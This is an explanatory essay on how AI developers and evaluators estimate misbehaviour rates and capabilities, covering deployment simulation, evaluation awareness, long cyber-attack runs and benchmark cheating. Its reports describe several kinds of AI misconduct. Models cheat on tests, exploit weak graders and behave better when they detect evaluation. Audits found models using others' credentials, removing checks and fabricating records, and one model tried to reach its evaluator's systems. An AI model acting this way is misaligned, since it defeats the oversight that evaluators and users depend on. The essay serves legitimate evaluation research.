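In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC developed quadratic logit decomposition, a partly analytic method. As Parulekar and Liu explain it, testers run the model on a set of inputs and record the final activations. They split each activation into a part that directly affects the target token and a remainder, and combine every direct part with every remainder. A thousand real activations yield a million artificial ones, some of which may trigger the target token even if none of the real ones did.

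The method treats the two parts as independent. It first rescales the activations to remove correlations between them, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at the extremes. In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, the method overestimated the rarest probabilities.

The splitting method usually did better than Wu and Hilton's method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but Wu and Hilton's did better when underestimates counted much more. Someone deciding whether to release a model that might be dangerous could reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate risk. But if the method also overestimates the risk from harmless models, it would give them little help in telling dangerous models from harmless ones.

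The most recent work replaces sampling with direct calculation. Parulekar and Liu report that Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer in a simple type of network with random weights. They describe each distribution by its cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and variance and continues with finer details of its shape. For wide networks with normally distributed inputs, this method can outperform plain sampling, including for rare events in which an output crosses a threshold.

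These networks are untrained, which makes their behaviour much easier to describe mathematically. Training a language model creates dependencies between its units, and its activations include extreme values that make a simple distribution misleading. Nobody has an exact formula for its inputs either, which are text that people write. The results show that calculation can in principle beat sampling on rare events, but no one has yet done this for a trained language model.

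## Whether simulated use predicts real use

Sampling and calculation both give a failure rate for a particular set of inputs, but real users may send quite different ones. Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, including both those used to make the forecasts and others from after each release, so the forecasts can be checked directly against real use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

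OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (this part is the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
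4. Freeze the grading instructions for each type, grade the replies, and use the share that fails as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the model's real replies and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for the populations of three cities and then for their total. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI deletes GPT-5.2's last reply and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. If GPT-5.4 does a calculation in its browser and presents it as a search, the grader records a case of "calculator hacking".

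Keeping the grader's instructions fixed makes the two rates comparable, but it can also hide the grader's mistakes. A grader that misses half of all failures before release will probably miss about half after it too. The forecast may then look accurate even though both rates are far too low.

About 700,000 of the conversations came from GPT-5.4's release, and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so its rates may not hold for those uses.

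The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how a user would have responded to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. The first uses the previous model's rates as the forecast. The second tests the new model on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and uses earlier models' scores and real rates to convert the new model's score into a forecast. This second method covers only nine of the 20 types of misbehaviour, all of them disallowed content such as hate and sexual content.

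The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

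The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast came within 5% of the new rate. But the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would fall by 85%, when it actually tripled.

The strongest result is for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases and nine types of disallowed content, there were 27 changes in rate, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 (92%), while Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

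That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model passed every test prompt, so the scores could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10. Also, nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results for all 27 changes are relevant too. Over those, the simulation was right in 20 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

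Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, largely because some types of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. Calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The typical error is more informative. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7.

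Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat the forecast of no change. The data don't support it ($p = 0.66$). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

The test scores each forecast by how unlikely the real count was under that forecast, so errors on common types of misbehaviour affect the score most. The simulation's worse score on fabricated facts nearly cancelled its better score on lying about tools, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

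The no-change forecast is hard to improve on because many rates barely changed. The simulation came closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can reasonably treat a large predicted change as a warning, but has no good evidence that simulated rates predict real rates better overall than the previous rates do.

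### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real product does, or because people send the new model different messages. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these two causes by also replaying conversations from GPT-5.4's own release.

Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, which is the forecast. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own traffic. Then

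$$\frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{actual rate}}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The first factor holds the model and the kind of traffic fixed, so it measures errors in the simulated environment. The second holds the model and the simulated environment fixed, so it measures the effect of the different prefixes. The factors can partly cancel. If the first is 4 and the second is one half, the forecast is off by only a factor of 2.

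The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

Chance can't explain that error either. In 200,000 replies, the forecast rate corresponds to three or four cases of calculator hacking, while the actual rate would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed.

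Developers can look for environment errors before a release by having the current model replay its own traffic. When GPT-5.2 did this, the simulation gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, although the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was similarly low, at 36.5 against an actual 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change would have given a better forecast:

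$$56.0 \times \frac{36.5}{37.6} \approx 54.4.$$

But a bias measured on one model doesn't always apply to the next. The same correction would have lowered the forecast for sexual content from 92.1 to about 81, further from the actual rate of 110.2.

Prefixes caused smaller errors, but those errors may grow. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during those weeks, so users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation. Using the most recent conversations might help.

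### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors.

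The results changed at each stage. A small $p$ is evidence that the simulation is better than the method in that column.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | $p = 0.64$ | $p = 0.13$ |
| 20 April, after the improvements | $p = 0.20$ | $p = 0.006$ |
| Final, after the corrections | $p = 0.66$ | $p = 0.047$ |

The only forecasts made before release show no statistically significant advantage over either method. Williams and colleagues warn against calling the final result of the comparison with Challenging Prompts confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

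OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the update after release. One version of the paper's abstract calls them "outcome-blinded", and another calls them "registered, outcome-blinded". Both descriptions in the abstracts are accurate, but only the body of the paper explains that the predictions came partly from work done after the release.

The announcement is also inconsistent about calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. It says in one place that the simulation surfaced the behaviour before release, and in another only that the simulation would have done so. The paper supports the weaker claim, because the team ran that analysis afterwards. Finding a fairly common, already known behaviour is only limited evidence that the audit would find an unfamiliar one.

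For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new type occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases on average. But this conclusion depends on the audit never missing a type with at least 10 cases in the sample, and nobody has shown that it is this sensitive.

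### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and network services that have since changed. As a result, the language model that OpenAI uses to simulate the tools is unconvincing without help.

Williams and colleagues gave the tool simulator four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command gets its original result;
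- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 saw two versions of the end of a session, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. If it could not tell the versions apart, it would be wrong half the time.

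The improvement is large, but the team had tuned the simulator against the discriminator over eight rounds, so a different or stronger discriminator might detect clues that this one missed. The session record also helps least when the new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a good forecast.

It matters less that a simulation can fool a discriminator than that it gets the failure rates right. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, its misbehaviour rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. This suggests that the simulated tools were good enough for that purpose. But this is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because the same model tends to take similar paths, so more of the original results can be reused.

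### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT.

Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting failure rates correlated at 0.65 with the real ones on ChatGPT, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

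This is better than one might expect from conversations that are two or three years old and mostly very short. About two thirds have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Forecasts from WildChat were poor for six types of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. On average, errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other types. A few enormous errors probably dominate that average, since most forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat contains little agentic work, so even a million more conversations of the same kind would probably not help much.

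Outsiders also can't read OpenAI models' full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it replies. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly detect uncertainty left out of the reply without reading the chain of thought.

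Public prompts also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as careless answers, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. We can't tell from the rankings alone which explanation is right.

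Some outsiders may get direct access instead. Transluce, a research group, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A simulation may look realistic to people and still contain clues that a model recognises. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. One monitor searched the chain of thought for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, and another looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) is the source of the metagaming measure.

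| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

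Scheming here means secretly pursuing a goal that the developer doesn't want, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Across the traditional tests in the study, the classifier recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Its false alarms were largely real conversations in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

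In ordinary chat, GPT-5.2 could barely tell simulated conversations from real ones, which is a clear advantage of deployment simulation. But this doesn't show that later models will also fail to tell them apart.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

The AIME results show why a model's recognizing a test need not, by itself, distort the results. Almost every transcript looks like a test because it contains a competition problem, but the model rarely reasons about its graders. Being graded gives it little reason to solve an equation differently.

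*A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a forum post, distinguishes whether a model thinks it is in a test from whether it behaves as it would in real use. A model may behave normally even when it recognises a test, or it may miss that it is in a test and still behave differently in real use because the test left out something important. The error on calculator hacking seems to be an example of the second case, since the forecast was far too low even though few of the simulated chats looked like tests.

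To show that awareness of being evaluated changes behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. *WARP*, a 2026 study of web-browsing agents, did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On one set of tasks, telling the agents they were being evaluated reduced the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. An equally long message on another subject had no such effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop.

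Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can change its behaviour much more in one version than in another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%.

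peralice calls these results very tentative, and they concern one line in one environment. A model might also read the line as a hint to behave well, without having suspected a test by itself. Still, they are a warning against trusting a low cheating rate. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models on peralice's whole set of such environments, but it also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 does.

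Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

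The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. According to Infobae, 61.3% of runs succeeded when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with only 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that suspects a trick may mistake a genuine warning for the trick and ignore it.

Hsu and Arnesen then told the models directly about the evaluation. Telling them only that they were in one made no significant difference, but naming its correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This is better evidence than the comparison with real work, where the test cases matched the real cases only approximately, according to Infobae.

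*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. An evaluator therefore can't use a single "awareness rate" to determine whether a test result is too high or too low, because that depends on how the model's reasoning interprets the test's purpose.

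Researchers may also miss a model's awareness of being tested because the model never mentions it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined, and looked for unstated awareness in their internal activations. In Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The low rates of stated awareness in OpenAI's simulated conversations are therefore weaker evidence than the classifier's failure to recognise those conversations as simulated.

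### Why more runs don't help

Suppose that an agent misuses its permissions in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the test tasks, it will misuse its permissions in

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

of them, or 1 in 10,000. A million runs would produce about 100 failures and a precise estimate that is a hundred times too low.

Now suppose that every task uses the same simulated file server, which gives every file the same creation date. If the agent always takes this as a sign of a test, a million runs will produce no failures. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in a million, but the real rate is over 3,000 times higher.

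The same model sees the same clue in each run and responds in the same way, so one rule ("behave well if the dates match") determines its behavior in all million runs, even if the runs don't communicate. Together, they provide no more information than a single run about how the agent behaves in real work.

Changing the file server would help more than repeating the test. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three general remedies: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and directly suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested.

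Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested can show whether that awareness was holding back bad behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, describes removing the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned evaluation. Covert misbehaviour then increased, which suggests that the original test had underestimated it. But editing a model's reasoning creates an unnatural situation, so the new rate may not match the rate in real use.

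Simulations get harder to keep realistic as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) sets out what the company's different methods can reveal and where they fall short. As Infobae reports, OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI also warns that even in a replay of a real conversation, inconsistent responses from simulated tools can show a model that it is being tested.

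Despite OpenAI's results from June, a developer can't assume that a simulation that fooled GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 will also fool their successors. The developer has to repeat the check with each new model.

For some models, awareness of being tested has already made tests nearly useless as evidence of good intentions. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

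### What a replay can't contain

Deployment simulation can only test a new model on tasks that people gave an older one. If a new model can run a small business's accounts for a week, some users will have it do so, but their requests won't be among the older model's conversations. The simulation for each release may therefore miss the uses that the model's new abilities make possible.

New tools cause the same problem. Suppose OpenAI gives a model access to users' bank accounts for the first time. No old conversation includes a bank transfer, so the simulation can't estimate how often the model would send money to the wrong person. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

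A model that deliberately conceals its behaviour could defeat the method. The graders rely on the chain of thought to detect some types of deception, so a model might pass by keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning. It might also cause harm only when it got a rare opportunity, such as unsupervised access to its own training code, which would never arise in a million requests for recipes and essays.

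Simulated use can't measure very rare harm, even without concealment. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's scale, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen about 12,500 times a day. The methods for estimating rare failures could lower the limit, but only for failures that the old prefixes can trigger.

OpenAI therefore also uses adversarial audits, in which other AI agents use a lot of computing power to try to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such cases are evidence that models can misbehave in these ways, but not of how often they do, because an audit deliberately looks for situations that provoke misbehaviour.

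## What a few very long runs can show

Like adversarial audits, tests of long tasks support existence claims better than rate claims, because each run takes so much compute that testers can do only a few. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI ran the model ten times on the 32-step network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

The outcome of a long run also depends heavily on its early steps. An agent that misreads a file in the first hour may spend the next ten hours on an approach that cannot work, and the testers then learn nothing about how it would have handled the later stages. A thousand actions in one run therefore can't be treated as a thousand independent trials.

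Small differences in reliability also build up. Suppose that an attack takes 32 steps in a row and that an agent gets through each step with the same probability, whatever happened before. Then

$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30, \qquad 0.984^{32} \approx 0.60.$$

Raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points doubles the chance of finishing. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can retry a step, but it explains why a minor change to a model or its tools can greatly change the finishing rate.

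### Three completions in ten

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", three times. AISI concludes from this only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

Three completions in ten attempts give a very imprecise estimate of a model's completion rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts would have three or more completions, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

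AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. The interval for six in ten runs from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps a great deal with the interval for three in ten. The two versions of Mythos Preview together finished 9 of 20 attempts. If both had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six and three about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

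The later version may well be better. It also finished AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Those attempts show that a model can finish Cooling Tower, regardless of how the two versions compare on The Last Ones.

Counting completed steps gives more information about ten runs than counting completed runs. The earlier Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Counting only completed runs would rank it no higher than a model that got stuck on the first step. But steps within a run are not independent, so the sample size is still ten runs, not 320 steps.

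### What a failure to finish shows

Cooling Tower imitates a site with operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The earlier Mythos Preview could not finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The result therefore showed little about the skill the test was built to measure, and AISI did not conclude that the model is bad at attacking operational technology.

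An agent may also run out of tokens. On AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more. On AISI's smaller hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt.

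AISI's low token limit keeps results comparable from year to year. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that the tasks can no longer measure their ability. AISI also uses a simple harness, which lowers scores further. These choices are sensible for tracking a trend, but they make the results a poor basis for claiming that a model can't do something. AISI therefore states the conditions behind its estimates. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble the ones in the collection.

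A failure is better evidence of inability if the testers have worked hard at elicitation, which means getting the best performance they can from a model. They can try several harnesses, raise the token budget until extra tokens stop helping, and look at where the agent got stuck. If all ten attempts stall at the same step with most of the budget unused, more tokens probably wouldn't help. If the attempts are still advancing when the budget runs out, the result mostly reflects the size of the budget.

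### What a success costs

Mathematics offers unusually clear data on how results depend on spending. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each attempt could use up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. A solution counted only if it was a proof or disproof in Lean that passed the checking tool comparator. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

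Adamczewski and Bloom then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, often with bigger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. The table covers all their attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 47, 84, 150, 183, 218, 271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 154, 194, 247, 249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 363 |
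| 571 | 1 of 3 | 617 |

With a limit of 100 dollars, Astra would probably have solved one problem or none, since only two of these solutions cost that little. With 1,500 dollars and several tries, it solved five. The claim "Astra can solve 3% of these problems" is therefore incomplete without the cost.

Astra also disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this out of its score because the disproof cost $405 at Astra's real prices. OpenAI had not yet published those prices when they ran the benchmark, so their harness charged for Astra's tokens at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. They acknowledge that leaving out the disproof is an imperfect correction, because Astra paced its work by the remaining budget it was shown, and that figure was wrong.

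Running the benchmark at 300 dollars a problem costs about 20,000 dollars, or 10,000 for each of the two solutions. All the attempts together cost over 220,000 dollars, so the three extra problems cost roughly 67,000 each, although some of that money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again.

The repeated attempts also show that a single failure is weak evidence that Astra can't solve a problem. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only once each in three attempts. It made between two and five attempts at most of the problems it never solved. Three failures in three attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as 63%, so Astra may be able to solve some of these problems at about the same cost.

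When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, readers often can't make any of these calculations because they don't know how many problems the company tried or what it spent. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies that disclosed little about how they got them. Still, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the announcements as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

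*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's running list of solutions, shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's large release that month. Astra's 3% was a fair measure of one model at one budget, but it poorly predicted what AI would solve within two months.

The cost of successfully using a dangerous capability largely determines who can use it. Many more people can afford an attack that costs $500 in computing than one that costs $500,000. A developer who claims that a model can't carry out an attack should therefore have tested the model with at least as much computing as a serious attacker would pay for.

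### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model solved 60% of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The higher score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

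The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense a long history.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the model also began to lose its oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also show a very large effect.

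The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. People still confuse the two scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but much of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

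Safety evaluators who want to know the worst a model could do should generally use the higher score, because someone who wants to misuse the model will choose the harness that works best.

### When the model cheats

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, had a different problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy.

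METR's estimate of the time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rules disagree because they count cheating differently. Suppose an agent attempts one long task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers leave out the attempts where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A thousand attempts in the same proportions would give the same three rates.

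Each rule can produce a wrong estimate of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success overestimates a model that cheated because it was stuck. Leaving out the attempts with cheating assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded as often as it did in the rest, and in Sol's case it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Those gaps are why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

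METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. METR was right to rely on other evidence, since its own long runs could support almost any answer.

Models other than Sol also cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined for cheating on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates for five models, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it could easily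 produce the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in 12.6% of runs.

These rates include only attempts that a monitoring model detected. AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. Asking the tested models doesn't reliably identify the missed attempts, since the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand, and they know of no successful cheating in their published capability results. This check matters because Mythos Preview completed the attack in only three of ten attempts. If one of those completions turned out to be a cheat, the other two would still show that the model can finish the attack, but if all three were cheats, the result would provide no evidence that it can.

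A run that cannot measure a model's skill can still be evidence about its behaviour. AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. The attempt triggered an alarm and did no damage. It showed that a model may try to reach its evaluator's systems when honest methods fail.

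### Agents that were supposed to be separate

The calculations so far assume that one run can't influence another. This assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages while working on a hacking evaluation. What one agent learned could change what hundreds of others did, so their runs are not 1,200 independent results.

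Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain forbidden shortcut. Among 1,200 such agents, about one should find it. If that agent could tell the others and half of them copied it, testers would see about 600 agents take the shortcut. They might conclude that a typical agent has a 50% chance of finding it, which is 500 times too high.

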